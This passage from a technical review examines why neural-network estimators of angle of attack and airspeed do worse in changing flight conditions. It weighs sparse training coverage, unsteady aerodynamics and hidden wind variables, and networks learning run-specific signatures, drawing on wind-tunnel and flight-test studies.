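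The bend comes from flow separation. At low angles the air follows the surface of the wing, and the pressures change almost in proportion to the angle. As the angle rises, the boundary layer starts to detach near the trailing edge. The separation point then moves forward, and the pressure behind it levels off. Much of this can happen within a few degrees, so a training grid that is fine enough for ordinary flight may be too coarse for stall. Beyond the bend, where the lift curve is level or falling, two different angles can produce the same lift. More training examples can't resolve this ambiguity, so an estimator needs another signal to tell the angles apart.

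### Tests at withheld and sparsely sampled angles

An experiment on an airfoil held still can separate the effect of training coverage from the effect of movement. Bucquet, Braud and colleagues did this in simulation in *Sparse Surface Pressure-Based Reconstruction of the Flow Around a Thick Airfoil* (2025). They computed the flow past a section of wind-turbine blade at fixed angles of attack between 10° and 20°, and trained two small networks to reconstruct the velocity of the surrounding air from seven surface pressures. The networks do not output an angle of attack, but they recovered the direction of the wake well, and one can infer the angle from that.

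The researchers trained the networks at angles two degrees apart, except between 14° and 16°, where the flow begins to separate and they used one-degree steps. They tested the networks at those angles and at three new ones, 15.5°, 17° and 19°. The largest error in the velocity field was 2.9% at the trained angles and 6.6% at the three new ones. The blade never moved within a simulation, so a changing angle cannot explain the larger error.

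The test angle closest to the training data, 15.5°, did not have the smallest error. It was half a degree from the nearest training angle, while 17° and 19° were each a full degree away. Yet the error in the part of the velocity that departs from the training average was about 30% at both 15.5° and 17°, and 23% at 19°. In the straight-line bound, halving the gap cuts the error to a quarter, so equal errors at 15.5° and 17° would imply roughly four times as much curvature around 15.5°. The simulated flow does vary nonlinearly with angle there, since the strength of one of its main components at 15.5° differs from the value interpolated between 15° and 16°.

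Bucquet and colleagues also trained a separate model on 14°, 15° and 16° alone. This halved the errors at those three angles but did not reduce the error at 15.5°, which was missing from the training data.

In *Aerodynamic State Estimation of a Bio-Inspired Distributed Sensing UAV*, Ward, Mukherjee and colleagues put a foam model aircraft with 26 working pressure sensors in a wind tunnel. They held it still and recorded for 15 seconds at each combination of angles, up to 25° of attack and 45° of sideslip. They expected nearly linear behaviour at low angles of attack, so they spaced the points widely between −4° and 10° and spent most of their tunnel time on higher angles. They then fitted a neural network and a linear estimator to the same 70% of the points. The linear estimator multiplied each pressure by a fixed weight and added up the results.

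| Angle of attack | Network error (RMS) | Linear estimator error (RMS) |
|---|---|---|
| −6° to 8° | 0.82° | 0.52° |
| 10° and above | 0.33° | 0.61° |
| All angles | 0.54° | 0.58° |

The network did worst at low angles of attack, where the aerodynamics were simplest and the training data sparsest. Ward and colleagues suggest that it had too few points there, and that training to minimise squared error favoured the high-angle region, which had more. They also point to an earlier network by Araujo-Estrada and Windsor, which had a much larger training set, performed very well at low angles and had an overall error of 0.15°.

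The linear estimator worked with sparse data because its form was fixed in advance. Its angle-of-attack error leveled off once it was trained on 30% of the points. The number of examples an estimator needs therefore depends on how flexible it is as well as on how the flow behaves.

This is the clearest experimental support for the coverage explanation, since the aircraft was stationary and the physics should have been simple. But it compares two regions of the test that differ in more than data density. The network's largest error in the sparse region occurred at the maximum sideslip, where the fuselage disturbs the flow over the wing. Retraining the network with the high-angle data thinned to match the sparse region would show how much of the difference in error is due to density.

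A network tested outside the range of its training data has examples on only one side of the test state. *CoFINN* (2026) trained networks to predict the flow around aerofoils at five angles between −8° and 8°, then tested them at 15 others from −9° to 19°. One standard network's error in drag was 58% at −9°, just outside its training range, and 114% at 19°, 11° outside it. The average error over all 15 angles was 88%, so the network was probably poor inside its range too. Adding a physical constraint to its training, with the same five angles, reduced the error at 19° to 11%. The error therefore clearly depended on distance from the training data, but not on distance alone.

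### Gaps in flight data

Engineers can choose test points freely in a wind tunnel or a simulation, but flight data are limited to combinations of conditions that a pilot can safely hold. Brandl had about two hours and 20 minutes of usable data with the flaps up, recorded on a G70 ultralight in June 2017. The first network trained on a single segment of 1,900 seconds, or 38,000 examples. The segment contained glides and phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft trades height for speed, and little sideways motion. The network's errors grew when the flight became asymmetric or strongly dynamic. In one passage, the estimate from the largest version of this network departed from all the others for about 45 seconds and at one point dropped by 5°.

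Brandl's simplest check is to plot each input's range in the training data and in the test data, and see whether every test range lies inside the corresponding training range. In Brandl's view, nothing can be known in advance about the network's output when an input falls outside its training range.

A state can pass this check without having any training examples nearby, because the check tests each variable separately. On the graph of angle of attack against sideslip, the G70 data formed a cross, since it is difficult to fly at high values of both at once. The range check accepts any state within the rectangle around this cross, including the corners, where the network had no training examples.

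The problem gets much worse with more variables. Brandl's network took 11 inputs. If the range of each input is divided into five parts, the box that encloses the data contains $5^{11}$ cells, or about 49 million. The 38,000 examples can occupy at most 0.08% of them. Most of the empty cells represent combinations that an aircraft could not produce, such as a hard pull-up with no vertical acceleration, so it doesn't matter that they are empty. But the range check cannot distinguish these impossible combinations from possible ones that nobody flew.

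To measure local coverage, Brandl divided the training inputs into clusters and defined a density-closeness value for any state $x$ that falls in cluster $j$:

$$d(x) = \frac{n_j}{r_j\,\lVert x - c_j \rVert} .$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of training examples in the cluster, $r_j$ is its radius and $c_j$ is its centre. A state scores highly if it lies near the centre of a small cluster with many examples. A state 0.05 units from the centre of a cluster with 200 examples and a radius of 0.1 scores 200/(0.1 × 0.05) = 40,000. A state 0.4 units from the centre of a cluster with five examples and a radius of 0.5 scores 25.

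Brandl tried the measure on an artificial function with several peaks and then on the G70 data. In both cases the squared error tended to fall as the measure rose. But the measure grows without limit as a state approaches the centre of a cluster, depends on how many clusters the engineer chooses, and can't be compared between datasets with very different numbers of inputs. The analysis of the flight data also took 850 processor-hours.

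One result does not quite fit a simple coverage explanation. Of the ten training sets Brandl compared, the one that produced the best network had the highest density-closeness values but not the highest minimum. Brandl concludes that some very well covered points are enough to improve training. That may be true of the average error, to which densely covered regions contribute most, but the largest errors are more likely to occur in the most sparsely covered region, and those matter more for safety.

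### Withholding manoeuvres

Those ten training sets came from what Brandl calls manoeuvre-based cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, one divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. The division is usually random, but on a flight recording that would cause leakage between neighbouring moments, so Brandl divided the recordings by manoeuvre. To find the boundaries, an algorithm scored each five-second stretch by how steady and symmetrical the flight was. The steady stretches mark the boundaries because pilots normally settle into steady flight before starting a manoeuvre.

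Networks of three sizes all had their lowest error when the same part of the data was left out of training. That part consisted entirely of sawtooth glides, in which the aircraft repeatedly climbs and descends at a constant vertical speed. Five of the seven flights included such glides, so many similar ones remained in the training set. Only one flight included steady sideslips, so removing those would have left no examples. This pattern would be expected if the error depends on how well the training data cover the test state.

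The selected network had fewer error peaks than the first one and a more even uncertainty across the range of angles. Part of the improvement comes from how Brandl compared them. Both were tested on the entire dataset, including the training data, and the selected network had trained on about four fifths of it, while the first had trained on less than a quarter. Choosing the best of ten divisions also favours an easy test, because the withheld glides resembled much of the remaining data. The worst of the ten results would be more useful than the best for predicting how a network will perform in an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

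Brandl and Battipede (2021), in *Maneuver-Based Cross-Validation Approach for Angle-of-Attack Estimation*, presented the method as a way to reduce error peaks without altering the network, and as a guide to which manoeuvres are worth flying. They connected it with MIDAS, a European project to build an air data system with neural synthetic sensors. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Approaches for Synthetic Angle-of-Attack Estimation* attributes some of the difficulties with standard networks to a "noisy, sparse, and unbalanced training domain", and tests radial basis functions as an alternative. Each unit in such a network typically responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre, so a region crowded with training data has less influence on the fit elsewhere. Bang, Lerro and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Synthetic Air Data Estimation via Kalman-Aided Deep Learning Approach*, used flight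 logs from separate experiments to train their network and compare different versions of it.

### Filling the gaps by simulation

Brandl's data also contained little steady flight, about one steady example for every 100,000 dynamic ones by the thesis's estimate, and the estimates of angle of attack were more uncertain in steady flight. In the Sandia tunnel, the errors were smaller in the constant runs. If changing conditions were always harder to interpret, both networks should have done worse in them. The opposite results suggest that each network did best in the conditions most common in its training data.

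This result is only suggestive, because the ratio depends on how strictly one defines steady flight. In a later analysis, Brandl also found that the uncertainty varied little between flight conditions at the same pair of angles, and acknowledged that this conflicts with the earlier finding.

Adding simulated examples near the missing steady conditions did not improve the estimator. Brandl built a simulator of the G70, found 25 states of steady flight, disturbed each in 19 ways and simulated 100 seconds of motion after every disturbance. This produced more than 475,000 new examples at speeds from 19 to 55 m/s, concentrated around the missing conditions. Adding them to the flight data broadened the distribution of errors, and the best result still came from manoeuvre-based cross-validation on flight data alone.

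Brandl attributes the failure to differences between the simulator and the aircraft. The flight recordings did not include the throttle setting, and the manufacturer kept the shape of the propeller confidential. The simulated phugoid closely matched the real one, with a frequency of 0.36 radians per second against 0.35, but the short-period mode, a quick pitching oscillation in which the angle of attack changes, had a frequency of 3.11 radians per second in the simulator and 4.18 in flight. The simulated examples filled the right region of the graph, but their relationship between signals and angles was slightly wrong for the real aircraft.

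Engineers still use simulated data to fill gaps in flight-test data. Sahu, C and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System*, trained a network on flight-test data and added simulated data where there were gaps in the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft is meant to fly. They then tested the network on further real flights. Showing whether the simulated data helped would also require testing the same network trained without it. In Brandl's work, that comparison did not favour adding simulated data.

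In *Data-driven synthetic air data estimation system development for a fighter aircraft*, Karali, Uzun and colleagues (2023) generated all their training data with an F-16 simulator that they had modified to produce more realistic data. They covered the full flight envelope and trained a network on inertial and other signals. Its mean test errors were 0.53° in angle of attack and 0.25° in sideslip. They conclude that full coverage lets the network make accurate predictions in all feasible flight conditions.

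The figures support that only on average and only for the simulated aircraft. The mean covers the whole flight envelope, so it could include a corner with errors of several degrees. Half a degree of error also remained when no region was missing from the training data. Either the examples were still too far apart in places, or the error had other causes, such as sensor noise.

### Errors on the training data

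In the Sandia runs with changing speed, Smith and colleagues found training and test errors of about the same size. A shortage of examples does not easily explain this. A flexible model with too little data usually fits its training examples closely and goes wrong between them, so its training error is low and its test error high.

The coverage explanation is still plausible. The constant runs dominated the squared error, and the researchers kept the version of the network with the lowest validation error, so training may have stopped before the network had fitted the rarer speeds. Researchers could test this by weighting the windows so that every speed counts equally, or by training on the changing runs alone. If the training error stayed high even then, a shortage of examples would be very unlikely to be the cause.

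The constant runs do not settle the matter either. Their error did not rise systematically when the researchers withheld half of each run, but that still left eight seconds, or about 500 separate windows for training and validation at a single speed. The result shows that 500 windows work about as well as 900, but not how well six would work, the number available for each 1 m/s band in the worked example. A direct test would be to thin a constant run to six windows and retrain. If the error climbed to that of the changing runs, too few examples would be a sufficient explanation. If it stayed near 2 m/s, something about the change itself would have to be responsible. Smith and colleagues do not rule out either explanation for the runs in which the angle varied.

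## The second explanation: changing conditions are harder to read

Smith and colleagues also suggest that speed and angle may be "inherently more challenging to estimate during transient changes in flow". If so, even thousands of extra training examples would not make the error in changing runs as low as in constant ones, because signals recorded during a change would contain less information about the speed and angle at that moment.

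A standard result about squared error makes this claim precise. Let $x$ be the sensor signals, $y$ the true angle or speed, and $m(x)$ the average of $y$ over all the occasions that produce the signals $x$. For any estimator $f$,

$$E\bigl[(f(x)-y)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(f(x)-m(x))^2\bigr] + E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)\bigr] .$$

More training data can reduce the first term on the right by bringing $f$ closer to $m$, but it cannot reduce the second term, which is the spread among states that produce identical signals. Suppose a wing gives the same readings at 14° while pitching up and at 18° while pitching down, and both happen equally often. The output that minimises the squared error is 16°, which is wrong by 2° every time. An estimator that also received the pitching direction as an input could get both right.

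Changing conditions can add error in four ways. The air takes time to adjust to the wing, and the signals can depend on wind or past motion that no sensor records. Both effects can create the kind of ambiguity in the example. In addition, each training label averages over a window in which the state is changing, and filters delay the output. Engineers can often correct these last two errors, which are errors of timing.

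### Air that lags behind the wing

When a wing pitches up, the pressures on it do not settle at once. Air moving at speed $V$ takes a time $c/V$ to cross a wing whose front-to-back width, or chord, is $c$, and the wake goes on affecting the lift after that. Engineers compare this time with the pace of the motion through the reduced frequency,

$$k = \frac{\omega c}{2V} ,$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the pitching in radians per second. It is the fraction of the oscillation, in radians, that the wing completes while the air travels half a chord.

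Engineers customarily treat the flow as quasi-steady when $k$ is below 0.05, assuming that the forces depend only on the angle at that moment. Malarczyk and Hultmark (2026), in *Modern aerodynamics models do not capture important unsteady forces and delays*, trace this limit to Theodorsen's theory of small oscillations far below stall. Even in that regime, Theodorsen's function at $k = 0.05$ reduces the lift response by about 8% and delays it by about 8° of the cycle. If a wing oscillates by ±5°, an estimator calibrated on steady lift would be wrong by up to 0.8°, ignoring smaller effects of the pitch rate.

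Near stall the lag is much larger. Malarczyk and Hultmark put a thick, symmetrical wing section with 32 pressure taps in a tunnel filled with compressed air. The section stalled at about 23° when held still. They then pitched it from 18° to 28° at reduced frequencies between 0.001 and 0.1 and compared the pressures with those measured at fixed angles. In every case the lift rose above its steady peak and stall was delayed.

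In the faster movements, the wing went through dynamic stall. The flow near the surface reversed and rolled up into a vortex near the leading edge, and the low pressure under the vortex kept the lift high until the vortex moved downstream off the wing. When a wing pitches back down, the flow generally reattaches at a lower angle than it separated at, so the pressures at a given angle depend on the direction of movement (hysteresis). A network trained only on fixed angles and given the pressures at a single instant cannot account for this dependence.

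At $k = 0.001$, the air travels about 1,570 chord lengths during the ten-degree movement. A drone with a 0.2 m chord flying at 15 m/s would take 21 seconds to travel that far, and few engineers would call a ten-degree change over 21 seconds a transient. The comparison is only illustrative, because the tunnel's Reynolds number was about 30 times that of such a drone. The fixed-angle data came from a separate test at a different speed and air pressure, so small differences between the two tests may explain part of the discrepancy at the slowest rate.

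In ordinary manoeuvres, $k$ can easily exceed the usual limit. The same drone pitching up and down twice a second has a $k$ of 0.08. The G70 ultralight's short-period oscillation, at 4.18 radians per second, has a $k$ of about 0.07, assuming a 1.2 m chord and a speed of 35 m/s.

Flow lag, however, is very unlikely to explain the half-degree errors in the Sandia cone's sweeps. At 1,087 m/s, air crosses the cone's 0.517 m length in about half a millisecond. Even if the cone turned at 10° per second, its angle would change by only 0.005° in that time. Turbulence near the wall moves more slowly than the main flow, but at half the speed the change would still be only about 0.01°.

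Gusts are harder to read because the air changes before the aircraft has moved. *Low-Order Flow Reconstruction and Uncertainty Quantification in Disturbed Aerodynamics* (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the flow and lift of an aerofoil from a few noisy surface pressures. The network's estimates were highly uncertain, particularly while a gust was interacting with the aerofoil. During the encounter, the most informative sensors were at first those on the upper (suction) surface and later those on the pressure side. The study attributes the uncertainty to randomness in both the model and the pressure readings. More data could reduce the model's share of the uncertainty, but not the noise in the readings.

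Estimating lift should be easier than estimating angle in such conditions, because lift is the sum of the surface pressures at that instant, whatever the wing did before. *Lift Coefficient Estimation for a Rapidly Pitching Airfoil* (2020) used this fact to estimate lift from four pressure sensors during irregular pitching. The pitching motions reached reduced frequencies of up to 0.51 and were absent from the training data. To estimate the angle from the same pressures, a network would also have to correct for the lag.

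Networks can sometimes make good estimates from unsteady signals, though. *Aerodynamic state and loads estimation using bioinspired distributed sensing* reports that networks using pressure and strain from a wind-tunnel wing estimated every variable well, even in the stall region, where the signals became unsteady. A linear estimator was less accurate for angle of attack and airspeed. The results show that a network can average out a good deal of turbulence. But separated flow fluctuates even around a stationary wing, so accuracy in stall does not guarantee accuracy during a rapid pitch-up.

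### Moving labels and late outputs

Smith and colleagues assumed that the speed and angle were nearly constant within each 16-millisecond window. If the angle changes at 10° per second, it moves by 0.16° during a window. Averaging the label over the window is not itself a problem if the vibration responds evenly to the whole window, because the label then describes the middle of the movement.

Label averaging is a negligible source of error at Sandia, even allowing for a mismatch in timing. Depending on where a window's one or two reference readings fall, their average time can differ from the middle of the window by up to 3 ms, or 0.03° at the assumed 10° per second. The cone would have to turn at more than 160° per second for this mismatch to cause an error of half a degree. If the speed changes by 10 m/s every second, the same 3 ms adds at most 0.03 m/s of error, while mean errors in the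 changing runs are 2–6 m/s. Averaging would not be negligible over long windows such as the glider team's two-second ones, which would cover 20° at 10° per second.

The median filter causes a longer delay. If the angle is changing steadily, the median of six windows corresponds to the angle at the middle of their 96 ms, 48 ms before the latest reading. At 10° per second, the output is about 0.5° behind. If an autopilot kept using this value until the next one arrived 96 ms later, the lag would grow to 1.4°.

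The cone probably moved more slowly than this. A path from 0° to 8.5°, down to −8.5° and back to 0° covers 34°, which averages about 2° per second over a 16-second run. At that rate, the 48 ms lag would cause an error of about 0.1°. The filter also cannot be the reason changing runs were harder, because it comes after the network, and the unfiltered estimates already had larger errors in those runs.

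Engineers can remove most of the delay, but they have to accept more noise. Instead of taking the median, they could fit a straight line through the six estimates and use its value at the newest one. If the errors are independent, the fit reduces their standard deviation by 28%, while a plain average reduces it by 59% but has the full lag. Which is better depends on how fast the state changes, so a fixed filter is always a compromise between steady flight and manoeuvres.

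### Wind and past motion that no sensor records

An aircraft's inertial instruments measure its acceleration and rate of rotation, and Brandl explains why these do not determine its velocity through the air. Part of a rotating aircraft's acceleration is $\omega \times V$, the cross product of its rotation rate and its velocity. This term does not depend on velocity along the axis of rotation, and it is zero in straight flight, where the rotation rate is zero. The rest of the acceleration combines changes in the aircraft's velocity through the air with changes in the wind, and an accelerometer measures only their sum.

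Estimators avoid this problem by inferring the angle from the aerodynamic force, but that requires assumptions about the wind, explicit or learned. Brandl describes an equation-based filter that assumed the wind changed slowly. In simulation, its error stayed below 1° during abrupt manoeuvres but rose to as much as 5° in a fast vertical gust. This is among the best evidence for the second explanation, because the filter was not trained on data, so gaps in training data could not have caused the error.

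Learned estimators can fail for a similar reason. Brandl and Battipede (2020), in *Effects of the Wind Field on the Synthetic Measurement*, tested a network for the MIDAS air data system on a manufacturer's flight simulator. The network corrected an initial guess at the angle of attack, which the software calculated as the pitch angle minus the climb angle. The software worked out the climb angle from the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the ground, measured by satellite navigation. The guess is therefore correct in still air but wrong when the air is rising or sinking. At an assumed airspeed of 60 m/s, a vertical wind of 2 m/s shifts the guess by 1.9°, and one of 15 m/s shifts it by 14°.

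The network's training data covered only still air. When Brandl and Battipede added steady winds from different directions, its errors stayed moderate while the vertical wind component was below 2 m/s. Above that, the errors became larger and more scattered. The inputs stayed within the ranges of the training data throughout, so they passed the range check. The wrong estimates looked like valid estimates for some other flight condition.

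Brandl and Battipede then removed the guess and retrained the network on the same data. The new version was much less sensitive to wind but less accurate overall. In any wind, it performed about as poorly as the original had in the strongest wind. The guess had contained useful information as well as error caused by the wind, and the remaining inputs could not fully replace that information, at least with that training set.

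These winds were steady, so a hidden variable can cause errors in constant conditions too. It becomes a problem of transients when the wind changes. Donofrio (2020), in *All weather, GPS free and data-driven synthetic sensor for angle of attack*, trained a network on windless manoeuvres from a simulator of a Leonardo prototype. The network was still accurate in a constant horizontal crosswind of 35 knots. With a smaller crosswind plus a gust with a vertical component, one manoeuvre produced a nearly constant error in angle of attack of between 2.4° and 3°, against a target of 1.5°, although the estimate kept the right shape.

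In a wind that rose and fell like a sine wave, the network followed the general movement of angle of attack and sideslip but misjudged the peaks, most severely in sideslip, where the errors reached several degrees. Donofrio's remedy was to add manoeuvres that would teach the network more about transients, which assumes that the errors came from gaps in the training data. That may be right, since a network fitted to few extreme values tends to pull its estimates towards the middle. But the wind's rate of change also reverses at a peak, and the network's only inputs about change were the rate of change of airspeed and some rotation rates. The errors could therefore also come from having too little information about how conditions were changing, and the test does not separate the two causes.

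In the Sandia tunnel, the hidden variable might be the temperature of the wall. A run lasts 16 seconds, but a temperature change takes tens of seconds to spread through the 12.7 mm of stainless steel. When the gas temperature changes, the wall and the sensors attached to it are still adjusting to earlier conditions, so the same flow speed could produce slightly different signals depending on those conditions. However, the wall also warms during constant runs, and the network estimated those well.

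### Errors on windows the network had already seen

The changing runs at Sandia had larger errors even on their training windows, as the second explanation predicts. If each signal is compatible with a range of states, the term $E[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)]$ is the same for familiar and unfamiliar windows, and a network that has not memorised its examples will have about equally large errors on both.

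But that term depends on which states are in the data as well as on the physics. Suppose that one window of vibration fixes the speed only to within a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 m/s, whether or not the speed is changing. Suppose also that the training speeds in that neighbourhood have a standard deviation $\tau$. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the smallest possible root-mean-square error is

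$$\frac{\sigma\tau}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} .$$

The error is just under 1 m/s when the speeds are within 1 m/s of each other and almost 5 m/s when they are spread over 40 m/s, even though the windows are equally noisy in both cases. In the clustered data, the network can largely ignore the noise because it has learned that the speed is nearly always the same.

A constant run is an extreme example, because all its training windows share one speed. Once the network has identified the condition, it can output that speed regardless of the noise in each window. In a changing run, its estimate has to depend on each window, including the noise. Sparse sampling at each speed can therefore raise the training error without any flow lag, and without the overfitting that scarce data usually causes. The constant runs also dominate the squared error, as discussed earlier, which would add to the effect.

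A lag would put the estimates consistently behind the reference, but Smith and colleagues saw them fluctuate around it. This is evidence against lag, but weaker than it seems, because the Reynolds number fell in all three runs with changing speed. A regular lag would therefore always have had the same sign, and the network could have learned to correct for it. In a run where the Reynolds number rose, such a correction would show up as an error.

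The median filter also helped most in runs Z-5 and Z-7, both with changing speed, so much of their additional error must have varied from one window to the next. Either noisy windows combined with thinly spread speeds or vibration that is truly less regular during a change would explain this well, and there is no way to tell which from the 16 runs.

### Giving the network a memory

If the difficulty comes from past motion, a network that receives past signals should do better. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers from each time step to the next, so its output can depend on earlier inputs. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common type that learns what to keep and discard.

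Ye, Song and colleagues (2023) made the clearest comparison in *Semi-Aerodynamic Model Aided Invariant Kalman Filtering for UAV Full-State Estimation*. They used about 40 minutes of recordings from several drones of the same type to compare an LSTM with a feedforward network, which treats each moment separately, and with a least-squares fit of an aerodynamic model.

| Method | Angle-of-attack error (RMS) | Sideslip error (RMS) |
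|---|---|---|
| Least-squares model | 3.56° | 4.00° |
| Feedforward network | 2.26° | 3.67° |
| LSTM | 0.99° | 2.73° |

The LSTM's error was 56% lower than the feedforward network's in angle of attack and 26% lower in sideslip. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's ability to use a short history of the flight. The advantage is hard to interpret for two reasons. The LSTM had 200 hidden units and the feedforward network had 100, so memory was not the only difference. The target angles also came from a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, rather than from a vane. A network with memory is naturally better at reproducing the output of such a filter, even when that output is inaccurate.

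There is a good physical reason to expect some benefit. Bang and colleagues derive their choice of inputs from the equations of motion. With the wings level and no sideslip, their equation for the angle of attack $\alpha$ reduces to

$$\dot\alpha = \dot\theta + \frac{a_z\cos\alpha - a_x\sin\alpha + g\cos(\theta-\alpha)}{V} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the pitch angle, $a_x$ and $a_z$ are the accelerometer readings along the body and downwards through it, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and a dot marks a rate of change. The instruments on the right determine how fast the angle is changing. To get the angle itself, one has to add up those changes from a known starting point, and a single reading is not enough for that.

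Errors also accumulate in the sum, so a longer history does not always help. Bang and colleagues gave their network between 32 and 256 past samples and found the lowest average error at 64. The equation also leaves out changes in the wind, and a network cannot use past samples to recover a gust that did not affect the signals.

Other work supports the use of memory less directly. *Modelling the unsteady lift of a pitching NACA 0018 aerofoil* gave a network an internal state and used it to predict lift from the history of the angle. The network was accurate over a wide variety of pitching frequencies and did better than a classical model of dynamic stall. An air data sensor has the reverse task, but the result shows that much of the lag is regular enough to learn. In *Wind Estimation Using Quadcopter Motion* (2019), an LSTM trained on simulated winds that stayed constant and then jumped to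 a new value could estimate turbulent wind. The drone had to follow a path similar to the one in training, and the data had to stay within a fixed range, so memory did not remove the need for coverage in the training data.

Designers can also lose the benefit of a network's memory when they select its inputs. Sahu and colleagues used a recurrent network to estimate angle of attack and sideslip, but selected its inputs by their correlation with the two angles. Ordinary correlation compares values recorded at the same moment, so a signal that leads or lags the angle by a quarter of a cycle, as pitch rate can, may have a correlation near zero and still be very informative to a network with memory.

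### Holding and sweeping through the same angles

An experiment to separate this explanation from poor coverage would have to record the same states both when held steady and when changing, and give the network the same number of training windows at each state. The Sandia data cannot separate the two explanations, because changing conditions always had fewer windows per speed or angle.

In that tunnel, experimenters could divide a ten-degree range into 20 half-degree bands and collect 300 separate 16-millisecond windows in each. A cone held still needs 4.8 seconds per band. At 1° per second, it crosses a band in half a second, so about ten passes are enough. At 10° per second, each pass gives only three windows, so they would need about 96 passes. Each case takes 96 seconds of recording in total, or six runs of the tunnel, plus the time lost in reversing direction. The experimenters should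 scatter the held angles within each band. Otherwise the network could learn 20 fixed answers, which would again give constant runs an advantage.

The experimenters would train separate networks for each rate on 10, 30, 100 and all 300 windows per band, and test them on complete runs left out of training. If coverage is the only cause, networks trained on the same number of windows should have the same error at every rate. If movement itself is the problem, the errors should level off as the training data increase, at a higher value for faster sweeps. Sweeping in both directions would reveal a lag, because a lag would make the error change sign with the direction. Repeating the analysis with shorter windows would show how much the averaging contributes to the error.

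For a drone wing, the rates should be chosen by reduced frequency, and the angles should fall on both sides of stall. An error that depends on the rate only near stall would suggest that the airflow is the cause, while an error that depends on the rate at every angle would suggest a problem with the timing of the labels or the sensors. The glider team nearly had the necessary data in 2013, because it recorded sweeps and sudden steps, which it didn't use, on the same mount as its fixed positions.

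## The third explanation: the network recognises the test run or the simulator

Some of the low errors in constant conditions may overstate how well the networks estimate speed. The explanations based on coverage and on transients assume that these low errors reflect real accuracy, and address only why errors are larger in changing conditions. If each recording has a distinctive feature, such as a particular gas temperature or a faint electrical hum, a network can learn which recording a window comes from and return the speed that goes with it. It would then do well on any test drawn from the same recordings and badly on a new one. Constant runs would benefit most, because each has only one speed.

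Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that the network for the Sandia cone is "partially leveraging run-specific signatures correlated with velocity and AoA" (angle of attack).

### Naming the run instead of measuring the speed

Suppose an experimenter records four runs, each at a constant speed, and nearby equipment adds a hum to the sensor signals. The strength of the hum differs from run to run for reasons unrelated to the air.

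| Run | Strength of hum (mV) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1,040 |
| B | 1 | 1,060 |
| C | 4 | 1,080 |
| D | 2 | 1,100 |

A network can get a perfect score by learning that a 3 mV hum means 1,040 m/s, a 1 mV hum means 1,060 m/s, and so on. The hum is as strong in the middle of a run as at the ends, so a centre-block holdout gives an error of zero. If the experimenter repeats the four speeds on another day, when the hum takes one of the same four strengths at random, the network's estimates are unrelated to the true speed and the average error is 25 m/s. Training does not discourage this rule, because fitting the hum and fitting the turbulent vibration both reduce the squared error, and a steady hum is easier to fit.

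This rule even does fairly well when the speed changes. If the speed falls steadily by 40 m/s during a run, a network that recognises only the run will minimise its squared error by returning the run's average speed, which is also the speed at the middle of the run, where the test block is. The mean test error is 1 m/s with the middle 10% withheld and 5 m/s with the middle 50% withheld, while in a constant run it stays at zero. Recognising runs would therefore produce the pattern that Smith and colleagues found, in which withholding larger blocks raised the error in changing runs but not in constant ones.

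Smith and colleagues' other results rule out a network that only recognises the run. In the example, the training windows lie towards the ends of the run, where the run's average speed is wrong by about 11 m/s, so such a network would have a far larger training error than test error. They found the two errors about equal, and their network's estimates followed the changes in speed and angle within each run. But the published tests do not rule out a network that uses a run's signature to get close to the right speed and the vibration to adjust the estimate.

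### What could identify a run

Temperature is an obvious candidate for a cue the network could use at Sandia, because within each nozzle it determines the reference speed, which is the label. Heat could affect the voltage from the piezoelectric tiles or the stiffness of the epoxy that holds them. A network that used this effect would be accurate in the tunnel but could be wrong in flight, where the air can be warm or cold at any speed.

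Density could mislead a network in the same way. The pressure fluctuations that shake the wall tend to grow with dynamic pressure, $q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$. If the density $\rho$ doubled between two runs while the speed $V$ rose by 3%, $q$ would rise by 112%, nearly all of it because of the density. A network could learn to associate stronger vibration with faster flow when the vibration mostly reflected denser gas. Unlike the hum, this is a real aerodynamic effect, but the link between density and speed comes from the tunnel's settings, whereas an aircraft can fly at the same speed at many altitudes and therefore at many densities.

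In the sweeps, the network might infer the angle from the time since the start of the run. The wall warms during a run, so the signals may reflect elapsed time. All six sweeps descended from 6° to 3° in the withheld middle. If the training data stopped near 6° and resumed near 3°, a network that interpolated smoothly over time would produce a descent without detecting the angle. Running one sweep in a different order would test this.

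Electrical noise is harder to assess. Smith and colleagues removed electromagnetic interference from the voltages, but traces too weak to see on a plot could still differ between runs. How the sensors are mounted is less likely to identify a run if the tiles stay glued in place throughout the experiment, but it could matter on a second cone with a slightly different layer of glue.

The researchers could test this explanation directly with the existing recordings. Runs Z-1 and Z-3 had the same nominal conditions, so they could train on every run except Z-1 and test on Z-1. The training data would still include that speed, from Z-3. If the error rose well above the centre-block result, it would probably be because the training data no longer contained Z-1's own signature. They could do the same test for the sweeps with runs NZ-1 and NZ-2.

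Engineers who diagnose bearing faults from vibration have found the same problem in their data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) compares ways of dividing bearing recordings into training and test sets. In one dataset, accuracy reached almost 100% when segments of the same recording, or repeated recordings made under the same configuration, appeared in both sets. Every split that put the same bearing in both sets gave over-optimistic results. Identifying the bearing is enough to determine whether it is faulty, just as identifying a constant run is enough to determine its speed. The study counts any division of one continuous recording between training and test sets as leakage, even when the segments do not overlap, and this includes a centre-block holdout.

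### Six ways to withhold data

The table lists the main ways to split the data, roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Data withheld for the test | What a low error can show | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | The network can fill in moments between its training windows | Matching test windows to near-copies |
| The centre block of each run | It works on a separate stretch of a run it has trained on | Recognising the run |
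| Whole manoeuvres | It can handle a manoeuvre it has not trained on, if similar ones remain | Recognising the flight from that day's weather, loading or sensor offsets |
| Whole runs or flights | It works on a new recording from the same equipment | Reliance on clues common to all the runs, such as a fixed link between density and speed |
| A whole operating condition, with every run that contains it | It can estimate a speed or angle with no training examples | Reliance on the particular tunnel, aircraft or sensor installation |
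| A different aircraft | What it learned carries over to another vehicle | Failure on aircraft unlike either one |

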